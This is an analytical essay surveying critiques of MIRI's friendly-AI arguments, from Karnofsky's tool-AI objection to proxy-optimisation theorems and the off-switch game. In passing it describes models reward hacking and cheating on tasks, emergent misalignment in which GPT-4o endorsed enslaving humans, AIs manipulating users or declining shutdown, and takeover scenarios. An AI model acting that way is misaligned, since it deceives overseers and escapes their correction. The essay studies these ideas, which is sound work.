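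Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman thought it impossible to specify friendly goals, at least for anyone who wants a guarantee. In *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis in 2011, they argued that people would first have to agree on the best ethical system, which they have failed to do in over two thousand years. They gave the example of a child asking a robot babysitter for ice cream. Under a definition they quoted from Yudkowsky, a friendly being does what people ask unless this causes involuntary pain, death, bodily alteration or a violation of someone's personal environment, so the robot should say yes. But it may know the risks of sugar and of too little fat, and it may notice that the child is sad or has not had dinner. More computing power would help the robot predict the results of each choice, but not decide how much each result matters. Foresight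 Institute's *Do we need Friendly AI?* similarly complained that friendly AI researchers were trying to redo moral philosophy from scratch "and get it right this time".

But human babysitters manage without a complete theory of ethics, and a robot that makes the wrong decision about ice cream is not the disaster the Institute feared. The objection is stronger against coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. If people would still disagree about morality under those conditions, the AI would have little to act on.

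Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, argued that work on friendly AI was premature and that friendliness could not be guaranteed. He made his case in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), a written exchange with the Institute's director. Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. He argued that an adaptive system will derive new goals from its experience, which need not follow from the goals its designers gave it. The designers could keep its goals fixed only by controlling everything it experienced. Even then, people would disagree about what the goals should be, and a system with perfectly good goals could still do harm out of ignorance. Wang compared demanding a safe design to requiring parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. He thought friendly AI would have to come from education,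 and that researchers would learn how to educate AI mostly by working with "baby AGIs" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's).

Muehlhauser replied that an advanced AI might change its intermediate goals but would protect its final ones, much as Gandhi refuses the pill in the Institute's example. He conceded that Friendly AI might be incoherent and that "it looks impossible right now", but said it was worth studying because it might be the only way to a good future.

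The reply assumes that the AI has final goals that stay separate from everything it learns, and Wang denied that an adaptive system would have such goals. Wang was closer to the truth about how AI systems would get their behaviour. Companies now train language models on examples and feedback, which is more like education than like writing out a goal. But his argument does not support building such systems quickly. A reader commented under the dialogue that children routinely grow up to be awful people, so someone who thinks that making an AI is like raising a child has reason to be cautious.

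### Whether a clever machine would misread its instructions

Other critics thought the danger went away once an AI was intelligent enough. In 2006 Hibbard answered a version of Yudkowsky's example in which the AI fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He objected that an AI able to control the galaxy could hardly be too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky replied in 2011 that the failure has nothing to do with stupidity. Suppose programmers train a network on a million pictures of happy and unhappy people, and an AI's goal is to produce whatever the network labels as happy. None of the pictures shows a molecular smiley face, so the simplest rule that fits them all may well count one as happy. As in his earlier argument about nearly right goals, the AI could recognise the mistake and have no motive to correct it. Even if the programmers excluded every tiny face, the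 AI would turn all available matter into as many smiling humans as possible.

Loosemore (2014) developed Hibbard's objection furthest, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. In the story behind the title, an AI with the goal of making people happy puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. Loosemore pointed out that such an AI would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities unreliable and its reasoning sometimes wrong. It would have every reason to suspect an error when its programmers protest that the plan can't be what they meant, yet the story only works if it replies "I don't care". He thought any intelligent system would notice this contradiction and repair itself. In his view, the whole worry came from picturing AI as a logic engine with one explicit goal. Human minds seem to work by satisfying a great many weak constraints at once, and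 he noted that about seven billion of them existed, while there were no human-level logic engines.

Loosemore treats a goal as if it were a belief. An AI can be wrong about what its programmers wanted, and more intelligence will help it correct the mistake. But if its goal is to maximise a certain brain state, it reasons correctly when it chooses the dopamine drip. It can learn what the programmers want from their protest, but their wishes are not part of its goal. The AI contradicts itself only if it already aims to do what they meant, and giving it that aim is the task Loosemore thought unnecessary.

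Loosemore made a better point about AI that checks with people before it acts. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI rewarded for satisfying its programmers might rewire their brains so that they were satisfied. Loosemore asked why an AI that must get approval before it acts would rewire anyone before asking. A rule that blocks action until someone agrees does create different incentives from a score to maximise. So does the design Holden Karnofsky suggested in his 2012 objections to the Institute, in which the AI advises people and only they act. The designers would still have to define what counts as approval and whether a persuasive message counts as an action, but this is a smaller job than defining human values.

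Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the problem was easier than Nick Bostrom claimed in *Superintelligence*, a book that had brought many of the Institute's concerns to a wide audience. Bostrom had argued that programmers would find it hopelessly hard to reduce moral terms to code, and had compared the difficulty with that of computer vision. In his review of the book, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis 2014), Davis replied that Bostrom was already assuming AI that could see. He expected an understanding of ordinary human ethics to be "one of the easier problems facing AI". He also thought AI would need this understanding, because it can't follow stories or manipulate people without knowing what they consider right. Once an AI understands morality, he wrote, it is hard to see why getting it to act morally would be technically difficult.

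Davis suggested picking a set of admirable people who are now dead and instructing the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead so that the AI can't manipulate their opinions. He offered this only as a minimal standard that would stop an AI from killing or enslaving people, and admitted that it would be useless until AI had a very powerful understanding. He also took the risk seriously, and had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence.

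The Institute called his review one of the more substantive critiques of its core assumptions. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. It also argued that ethics differs from vision, where developers can easily see whether a system is improving and could even leave the problem to a blind but otherwise capable AI. With ethics, people disagree about the right answers, a failure need not make the system any less powerful, and developers can't trust an AI's advice on how to make it trustworthy. This is Hibbard's circle again, since somebody has to put the first good goals in before the AI can help with the rest.

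The reply addresses the last step in Davis's argument, from understanding morality to following it. It is a weaker response to his forecast that AI would come to understand morality fairly easily. That forecast later became central to a dispute about language models.

### What behaviour reveals about values

If people can't write their values down, an AI might learn them by watching what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that watching is not enough. Armstrong was affiliated with MIRI, which helped pay for the work, so this isn't an outside evaluation by the standard used here, though the proof's validity doesn't depend on its funding.

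They split a person into a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Now define a reversed planner, −p, that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so a person who wants R and pursues it sensibly behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and gets everything backwards. In chess, a perfect player who wants to win makes the same moves as a player who wants to lose and is perfectly bad at losing. Asking the player doesn't help by itself, because an answer is one more piece of behaviour, and the second player would get that backwards too.

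Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, who measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both parts adds only a few instructions, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are probably simpler still, such as a person who wants nothing and just happens to act this way. A realistic account has to include a lot of detail about human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

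The proof assumes that the observer already knows everything the person would do in every situation, so collecting more data wouldn't solve the problem. It also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. The two researchers only conjectured that the realistic explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and they supported this with evidence from psychology.

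People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about what sensible behaviour looks like, and that an AI would need some of these too. They called this "no reason for despair". So the theorem rules out learning values from behaviour without any assumptions, but it doesn't show that the necessary assumptions are many or hard to supply. One such assumption might be that people usually mean what they say about right and wrong, which would let an AI learn a great deal from written text.

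### Optimising an incomplete goal

Suppose designers settle for a proxy goal that covers most of what they care about. The simplest case has two good things, x and y, and 100 units of a resource to divide between them. Each has diminishing returns, so the true value is √x + √y, but the proxy counts only √x.

| Units for x | Units for y | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
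| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The proxy is a good guide from 10/90 to 50/50, where both columns rise, so a designer who tested the system only in this range would conclude that it worked. After that, the proxy keeps rising, from 7.1 to 10, while the true value falls from 14.1 to 10. The last unit adds the least to the proxy (0.05) and takes the most off the true value (0.95).

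The harm in this example is limited because y can't go below zero and x is still worth something. If y were a necessity whose value was the logarithm of y, the true value would fall without limit as y ran out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this can happen. In their model, the world has attributes that people value, all of which compete for limited resources, and the proxy leaves out at least one. They proved that optimizing any such proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily badly off if two conditions hold. Pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and something that the proxy omits must be able to fall low enough.

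Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but well-being is extremely hard to measure. In their simulation, optimising any two of these four attributes brings a gain at first but a loss later.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two remedies. If the AI can leave everything the proxy omits exactly as it was, any improvement in the proxy is a real improvement. This is difficult in practice, because nobody has a full list of what the proxy omits. The other remedy is to let people change the proxy as they go. In the table, they would tell the AI to increase x at the start and stop it at 50/50. For this to work, the AI must not waste resources, interfere with people's ability to change its goal, or change the world faster than they can react. An intelligence explosion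 would break the last condition, so an expert who expects slow progress has a good reason to be less worried about imperfect goals.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's objection that a proxy for human values can take everything into account and still be too simple. They therefore studied proxies that agree with human values almost everywhere. In one example, a railway junction has two switches and four possible settings. The AI values three of the settings exactly as people do, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide, so an AI that optimises hard enough will choose the collision.

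Their theorem generalises this. If the number of possible outcomes is finite and people regard none of them as perfect, a single wrong valuation is enough for a catastrophic proxy to exist. Even if an AI passed a test on 999,999 of a million outcomes, such a proxy could still exist. When people regard some outcomes as perfect, the AI has to be wrong about more outcomes before a catastrophic proxy can exist.

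These results show what could exist, but not how likely training is to produce it. The error has to make a terrible outcome look better than every good one, and most errors aren't like that. Catastrophe also follows only as optimising power grows without limit. Cross and colleagues concluded that designers should restrict how hard an AI optimises. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed one such design, which picks at random from the best few per cent of options. If one of a million outcomes were a catastrophe misjudged as the best, a design that picked from the top 1% would choose it once in 10,000 tries on average, whereas a pure optimiser would choose it every time.

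In other recent models, too, the danger grows with capability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a proof that a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless its proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. A sufficiently limited agent, however, can improve on the present with even a modest amount. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the proxy as the true goal plus some error. If extreme errors are more common than extreme successes, error makes up more and more of the highest scores as optimisation increases. Further optimisation then becomes useless, and in bad enough cases harmful.

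*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small flaw in a reward can lead an agent away from its intended goal. In the paper's main example, an agent can reach a large reward through an intermediate step, but must then wait a very long time for another chance. If the designers also give the intermediate step a reward one-twentieth the size, the agent earns a higher average reward by staying at that step forever and never reaching the goal.

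All these results support the Institute's claim that a nearly right goal can produce a very bad outcome, but they assume a fixed goal and an optimiser of great or unlimited power. Critics can reasonably answer that real systems may have neither a fixed goal nor that much power.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, the textbook author whom the Institute's supporters liked to cite, shared the worry about powerful machines with the wrong goals in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and he rejected giving a machine any fixed goal. He proposed a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and treats human behaviour as evidence about them.

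The main attraction is that an uncertain machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues proved a version of this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). For example, a robot might think that an action's value to a person is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Acting at once is worth 10 on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the robot asks first, the person will stop it in the 40% of cases where the action would do harm. In the other 60%, the action is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 overall, more than either alternative.

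This depends on the person usually being right. If the person decides wrongly in a fraction e of cases, asking is worth 18 − 26e, which falls below 10 once e is more than about 31%. A robot that expected its owner to be wrong more often than that would go ahead without asking.

Yudkowsky objected that the reason to defer also disappears as the machine learns. If the robot becomes sure that the value lies between 5 and 15, it gains nothing by asking. That is harmless if the robot is right, but a robot whose picture of human preferences was wrong from the start can become confident in a bad answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work on this danger by Smitha Milli and colleagues, including Russell. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies, because a machine that learns from behaviour must start with assumptions about how behaviour reflects values. So Russell's proposal replaces the problem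 of specifying values with that of specifying how to learn them. That is probably easier, and a mistake may be easier to catch while the machine is still uncertain.

### Proofs of safety

In *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, whose warnings about AI "drives" Loosemore had attacked, took up the Institute's idea of proving an AI safe. They argued that proof is the one kind of control that doesn't weaken as AI gets stronger, because not even a superintelligence can do what is mathematically impossible. A proof is easy to check even when it is very hard to find, so people could let an untrusted AI write both a program and a proof that the program is safe, and run the program only if a simple checker accepts the proof.

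David Dalrymple, Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and others developed a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the AI meets the specification within that model. The guarantee may be a probability rather than a certainty.

The Institute had wanted guarantees about an AI's aims, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about its results, which they would apply to an AI whose motives nobody understands.

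Wang had already raised the main difficulty in 2012, when he told Muehlhauser that whether an AI is safe is an empirical question, and that logic can prove theorems but not empirical conclusions. Andrew Dickson made the point at greater length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that a proof covers only a model of the world and that no one has accurate enough models of biology, minds or societies. To prove that a DNA-printing machine could never make anything harmful, for example, someone would have to know what every possible sequence does in a human body.

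The specification is the other weak point. As the railway junction shows, proving that an AI meets a flawed specification doesn't protect against the flaw. Supporters of the approach answer that they don't need a complete account of human values, only limits for particular jobs, such as keeping a power grid stable. This more modest aim is plausible, because engineers already prove useful things about some chips and software. But it would only produce safe machines for chosen tasks, which is much less than an AI with friendly goals.

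### Language models and human values

Most of these arguments date from before computers could give sensible answers about ethics. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 had weakened the Institute's case. The Institute's writers had expected great difficulty in stating human values in a form a machine could use, and Barnett argued that this part of the problem had turned out to be much easier than they expected. In his judgement, GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people could, and developers could query it whenever they liked. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

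Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that Barnett had misread them. They said they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting those values into its preferences, not just into its model of the world.

MIRI's earlier texts support both sides. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) wrote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that it is difficult to specify what we want, and surveyed moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to show why. In the same year, Muehlhauser told Wang that people couldn't tell an AI to do what humans want, partly because "we don't know what humans want". A machine that gives sensible answers to most everyday moral questions does reduce that difficulty. But MIRI had already distinguished understanding morality from being moral in its reply to Davis, long before such machines existed.

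Barnett's argument is strongest on the order of events. Language models learned a good deal about human values while they were still weak enough for developers to test and retrain them. MIRI had told Davis that people could build a self-improving AI without first solving safety, and that they could not safely leave the problem to the AI. An AI might therefore become dangerous before it understood what people wanted. Davis's forecast that giving an AI this understanding would be one of the easier problems has held up better than MIRI's doubts. The models' grasp of human values also eases the problem of the starting point, since developers can now write an instruction in ordinary language and expect the system to understand it.

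That doesn't make a language model's judgement a safe target for a powerful optimiser. Barnett's standard is how well a model judges ordinary cases, while most of the formal results concern the worst case. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this becomes a problem in training. Developers reward a model with scores that come from human ratings, other AI systems or automatic checks. Early on, a high score usually means a good answer. Later the model may reach kinds of answer that are scored unreliably, and learn to look good under evaluation without doing what the developers wanted. A better judge of human values would make this harder, but it would still make errors that the optimiser could find.

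A system can also correctly identify what people want and still do something else. METR reported in 2025 that a model which had cheated on its tasks would answer, when asked, that its users had not intended the cheating. This is a small-scale version of the "I don't care" that Loosemore thought no intelligent system could give. It doesn't show that more capable systems will behave the same way, because developers can train against cheating, and many language models do what their users mean most of the time.

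In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. The training had taught it nothing new about what people value, so it had presumably changed how the model used what it already knew. Yudkowsky called the finding possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that good behaviours are linked within a model and that training in some of them might also produce others. Betley and colleagues had needed only about 6,000 examples to push the model towards bad behaviour.

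## Reviews made for donors, 2011 to 2017

GiveWell, a non-profit that evaluates charities, kept getting requests to look at the Institute. GiveWell (2010) said in a blog post that AI carried enormous risks and benefits that deserved serious discussion, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, did most of the evaluation. He was independent of the Institute but was not an AI researcher, and for a long time he gave little weight to his own opinion of its arguments. When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the Institute's staff, they described, among other projects, a panel of well-known experts who would interpret research on subjects such as nutrition. He later complained that much of the Institute's work seemed unrelated to friendly AI.

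### The exchange with Jaan Tallinn

In May 2011 Karnofsky phoned Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped found Skype and supported the Institute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also spoke on the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn went on arguing by email for six weeks, and they allowed GiveWell to publish the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought the comparison assumed too much knowledge of the bomb. He thought there might not be one, or that the actions people expected to defuse it might be the most likely to set it off. He also thought the terms "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" were so vague that they most likely wouldn't apply at all to what actually happened.

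Karnofsky accepted that a very powerful AI might appear suddenly, but he doubted that self-improvement would produce it. A program can teach itself chess by trial and error because a computer can simulate the game perfectly. To learn general intelligence that way, he argued, a program would need a perfect simulation of the world. Without one, its makers would have to understand intelligence well enough to tell it which changes to its code were improvements. People who understood that much could write the intelligent program themselves. So an AI able to improve its own code would probably be powerful enough to transform the world without doing so. He also thought the brain's way of making predictions might be hard to improve on, since evolution had refined it over millions of years.

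Tallinn replied that evolution had worked with unsuitable materials and selected for the survival of genes, not for clear thinking. He expected a non-human mind to find plenty of easy improvements. He also thought developers would use early versions of an AI to help build later ones.

Tallinn was right about the developers, who now use language models to write much of their code. Language models also undermine the main premise of Karnofsky's argument. They acquired broad abilities from huge amounts of text, without a simulated world or anyone understanding intelligence well enough to write it down. Neither man had considered this route. Karnofsky's conclusion could still be partly right, because an AI that can do the whole job of an AI researcher would be extremely useful even if nobody let it work on its own design.

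### Whether a friendly goal would be safe

By 2012 Karnofsky no longer thought his doubts were a layman's misunderstandings. In May that year he published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with the Institute's supporters.

He asked readers to suppose that the Institute had built a superintelligent AI, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the Institute's formal argument that the AI's goal was friendly. If the Institute then switched the AI on, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. He based this objection to the Institute's plan on its own premise that a slightly wrong goal can be catastrophic.

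Karnofsky saw several ways the design could fail. The mathematics might not capture the values the programmers had in mind, or it might capture them correctly when the values themselves were catastrophic in a way nobody had foreseen. Or the goal might be fine and the AI's picture of the world wrong, in a way that came to light only after it had changed a great deal. Karnofsky quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, about cryptography, where researchers still find mistakes in security proofs, or in the definitions of security they rely on, after decades of practice that Friendly AI would not have. Karnofsky argued that complex plans usually fail when people can't test and correct them, and that this plan would risk the world on an untested theory.

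The size of the risk depends on how many such places there are and how reliable the checking is. Suppose a design has ten places where an undetected mistake would be fatal, and the experts have an 80% chance of getting each one right. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is about 11%, which is close to Karnofsky's estimate. With a 99% chance for each, it is about 90%. Nobody had any data on which figure was more realistic, and Karnofsky said he had no tight argument for his estimate.

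The Institute's main answer came from Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He agreed that most goals that look plausible at first would lead an AI to kill everyone, even if someone had proved that the AI would keep them. He thought such a proof was necessary, but that choosing the right thing to prove mattered more. He objected to the figure of 90%, arguing that the human mind is complicated but finite, with hundreds or thousands of distinct brain areas, not trillions, so the hidden traps must be finite too. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those sensible people would miss one. With two hundred years to work on the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong, Yudkowsky wrote, he would be "pretty relaxed about the outcome".

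That remark is a large concession, because Karnofsky's scenario allows only one guess. A finite problem can still be too hard for people who can't test their answers. Yudkowsky was right that the number was unsupported, but he had no evidence for a lower one. Karnofsky's objection, like other worries about imperfect goals, is weaker if progress is slow enough for people to correct mistakes.

### Tool AI

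Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the Institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a *tool*. His example was Google Maps, which compares routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He contrasted tools with *agents*. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool only displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives.

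The Institute had discussed "oracles", which answer questions, but Karnofsky thought it pictured them as agents locked in a box. A tool in his sense has no wish to escape or please anyone. It can misunderstand a question, but it has no reason to deceive the person who asked. He thought almost all existing software worked this way. He also thought a tool with general intelligence could help people solve the friendliness problem, because they could inspect its reasoning and experiment with goals before giving one to an agent. In his view, the Institute might be making a catastrophe more likely by preparing to build agents.

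Karnofsky answered some likely replies in the post. A tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it. It could also help improve its own design for a set number of rounds, and the result would be another tool. Some supporters had told him that people would build agents anyway in a race for power. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do that would also ignore friendliness theory, so preventing it would require security measures instead. This overlooks that a company can be in a hurry to sell an agent and still want to make it safe, especially if doing so is cheap.

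Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, read a draft of Karnofsky's post and generally agreed that its complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He put the complaint about tool AI in the second category. Karnofsky printed the comment at the top of the post and counted it in the Institute's favour.

Yudkowsky then supplied the missing argument. He said that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, not a design, and that the difficulties appear when someone tries to turn it into mathematics. Karnofsky had sketched a program for Tallinn that looped through all possible actions and reported the best, but no computer can check every possible plan. Even for Rubik's Cube, it took fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A tool that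 outdid people at problems like this would have to do original computer science and write its own code. Its recommendations would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user had asked for.

The tool might also be unable to explain its recommendations. The reason for a chess computer's move may be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence that would make a cancer-curing protein, people couldn't check that the protein would fold as predicted. The designers could program the tool to prefer plans that people understand, but it would then be choosing its words for their effect on people. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the tool tells him that he will die soon whatever he does. He then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

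This example does not apply to the tool Karnofsky described, which reports its results by a fixed procedure and is not scored on the user's reaction. But designers face a dilemma, because users may not understand a fixed report well enough to spot a dangerous plan, while a program that optimises its report has an incentive to manipulate them.

Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more specific proposal based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent, which no real computer could run. He suggested that if someone found a workable approximation, a program could calculate AIXI's best plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about the plan's effects. People would adjust the goal until the plans looked safe, then carry them out by other means.

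Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, by combining the predictions of an enormous number of possible programs. These programs might represent the world as atoms, as fields or in ways no person would recognise. AIXI's makers would have no way to find the part that stood for a city and check what a plan would do to the city. They also couldn't give AIXI a goal about the outside world. He said nobody knew how to give a system such a goal, even with unlimited computing power and a very simple simulated universe.

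Yudkowsky's answer shows that displaying the results, which Karnofsky treated as simple, was itself an unsolved research problem for AIXI, but not that a tool would be as dangerous as an agent. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not mean to deny completely that one might be safer than the other.

He also denied that tools are the natural form of software. Computers move data around their memory and cars correct skids without anyone's approval, and he argued that people notice the programs that require their input and overlook the rest. Leading AI researchers had proposed many supposedly obvious answers to the risks of AI, and none of the dozen or so people he listed had settled on tools. He therefore didn't think the Institute was negligent for failing to discuss them.

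Later events support parts of both men's views. Language models, the first widely used AI systems with broad abilities, began as tools that gave people text to use or ignore. They answer questions about cities and diseases in ordinary language, so the difficulty with AIXI's hidden representations hasn't stopped people from using them as advisers, though their explanations aren't guaranteed to be true. But Karnofsky had told Tallinn that people wouldn't connect such a tool to anything that acts until they were very confident it was safe. Companies now sell agents that consist largely of a language model in a loop that carries out its suggestions, even though METR found in tests that the models still sometimes cheat on their tasks.

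Tallinn had warned of this in 2011, pointing out that a trivial "master program" could repeatedly query a tool for the best next action and then perform it. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably right. A system administrator commenting on the 2012 post described the same progression in his own job. Once a program answers a question reliably, he lets it act so that it interrupts him less. So tool AI can be safer than agent AI and still fail as a plan, because the people who own tools have good reasons to turn them into agents.

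Karnofsky had also agreed in his emails that a very capable tool would be "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted, including control of the world. He thought research on friendly goals would be useless against this danger, because a malicious owner wouldn't apply it.

### A scenario with many conditions

Karnofsky also thought the Institute's scenario depended on too many things happening in a particular way. Computers already surpassed people in some fields, and the list was growing. He saw no public argument for a sudden jump from specialised systems to one vastly better at everything. Before such a system appeared, specialised AI might change the world or help researchers so much that any theory of friendliness written in 2012 would be useless. He had told Tallinn that the Institute's work was a bit like trying to design Facebook before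 the Internet was in use.

There might also turn out to be little difference between making an AI intelligent and making it friendly. The programmers of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could judge its intelligence only by whether it was helpful. Karnofsky thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would come to seem nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

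Tallinn had already made a similar complaint about Karnofsky's own position. In Tallinn's summary, Karnofsky was almost certain that the first general AI would be a tool, that running it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind of AI. Tallinn gave the combination a probability of less than 10% because it had "too many ANDs". Karnofsky replied that the summary wasn't exactly his view but might be close enough.

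Both complaints can be right, because there are many possible futures besides these two. Three independent conditions that each have an 80% chance of holding will all hold only about half the time. Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed more about who had the burden of proof. Tallinn thought the Institute's work was worthwhile unless someone could show it would not be needed, while Karnofsky thought the Institute had to make a convincing case that it would be.

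A donor might support the work despite a tiny chance that it would help, because the stakes were so high. Karnofsky rejected this argument, and noted that Yudkowsky and other leading figures at the Institute did too. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most supporters he met had relied mainly on it, and that for some time he had thought it was his main disagreement with them. But rejecting the argument does not settle whether to fund research on a scenario with a 5 or 10% chance of happening. A chance that large would justify some research if the research were good.

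Karnofsky listed other doubts besides his three objections: general AI might be far off, it might be less powerful than the Institute thought, and even a powerful unfriendly AI might prefer negotiating with people to attacking them. He wrote that if those had been his only objections, he would have found the Institute's case strong enough to invest in. So he did not refuse to recommend the Institute because he thought an intelligence explosion was too unlikely to worry about. He said only a little about that likelihood, mainly that self-improving algorithms had not produced many explosions in software so far.

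### The organisation

Much of the 2012 post was about whether the Institute was competent. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget. It had few impressive endorsements, and Karnofsky thought two of its famous supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, disagreed with its main arguments. He wanted the Institute to test itself by producing something outsiders could recognise as an achievement, and had suggested to Tallinn that this could be translation or speech-recognition software. Tallinn compared this to requiring that a cure for a terminal disease also have some other use.

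Muehlhauser accepted much of the criticism. He wrote under the post that when he became director and phoned the Institute's advisers, most of them said nobody from the Institute had ever asked them for advice.

Donors have good reason to care about all this, but it is poor evidence about the two claims. The lack of endorsements is slightly better evidence, because a convincing argument this important should have persuaded some eminent people. How much better it is depends on how many of those people had read the argument.

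### From objections to a formal review

MIRI (the Institute's name from 2013) gave outsiders something more definite to assess. In October 2013 Karnofsky discussed its strategy with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. According to Open Philanthropy's record, Yudkowsky said he needed to describe open problems in friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook at first. Muehlhauser mentioned mathematical work on probability and logic that Paul Christiano had been developing since a workshop in November 2012. Referees can judge a theorem more easily than a scenario, but a correct theorem may have nothing to do with whether AI will be safe.

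Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell's work with the foundation Good Ventures, considered a large grant to MIRI in 2016. When it announced its decision, it said that MIRI's work had been especially hard to evaluate because the research didn't fit any academic subfield and few people had the right background to assess it. So it set up an unusually thorough review.

Open Philanthropy began by asking MIRI for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. It asked for work by newer staff, partly to see what an extra researcher might contribute. It also wanted to avoid papers that Christiano had helped to write, since he was now one of its four technical advisers, along with Amodei, Steinhardt and Christopher Olah. MIRI sent four papers, one an unfinished draft, and presented a fifth result in person.

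Two of the four advisers reviewed each paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. It found only one outside reviewer for one of the papers, because so few people had the right background. The fifth result was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and its relevance to safer AI. At the end, he, Karnofsky, the programme officer Nick Beckstead and the advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

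Several of these people had been involved for years, though the eight outside reviewers were new. Amodei had spoken on the call with Tallinn, commented on a draft of the 2012 post and taken part in the 2013 conversation. Beckstead had also commented on the draft. The criticisms of 2011, 2012 and 2016 therefore come from overlapping groups, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

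### What the papers were about

One paper dealt with *reflection*, a system's reasoning about its own reasoning. MIRI imagined an AI that accepts a change to itself only if it can prove that the new version is trustworthy. If the new version also acts on proofs, the AI has to prove that whatever the new version proves is true. Theorems by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb rule this out when both versions use the same logical system. The AI can prove this only about a version with a weaker system, so each round of self-improvement would leave it able to prove less. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had implemented a partial workaround in HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs.

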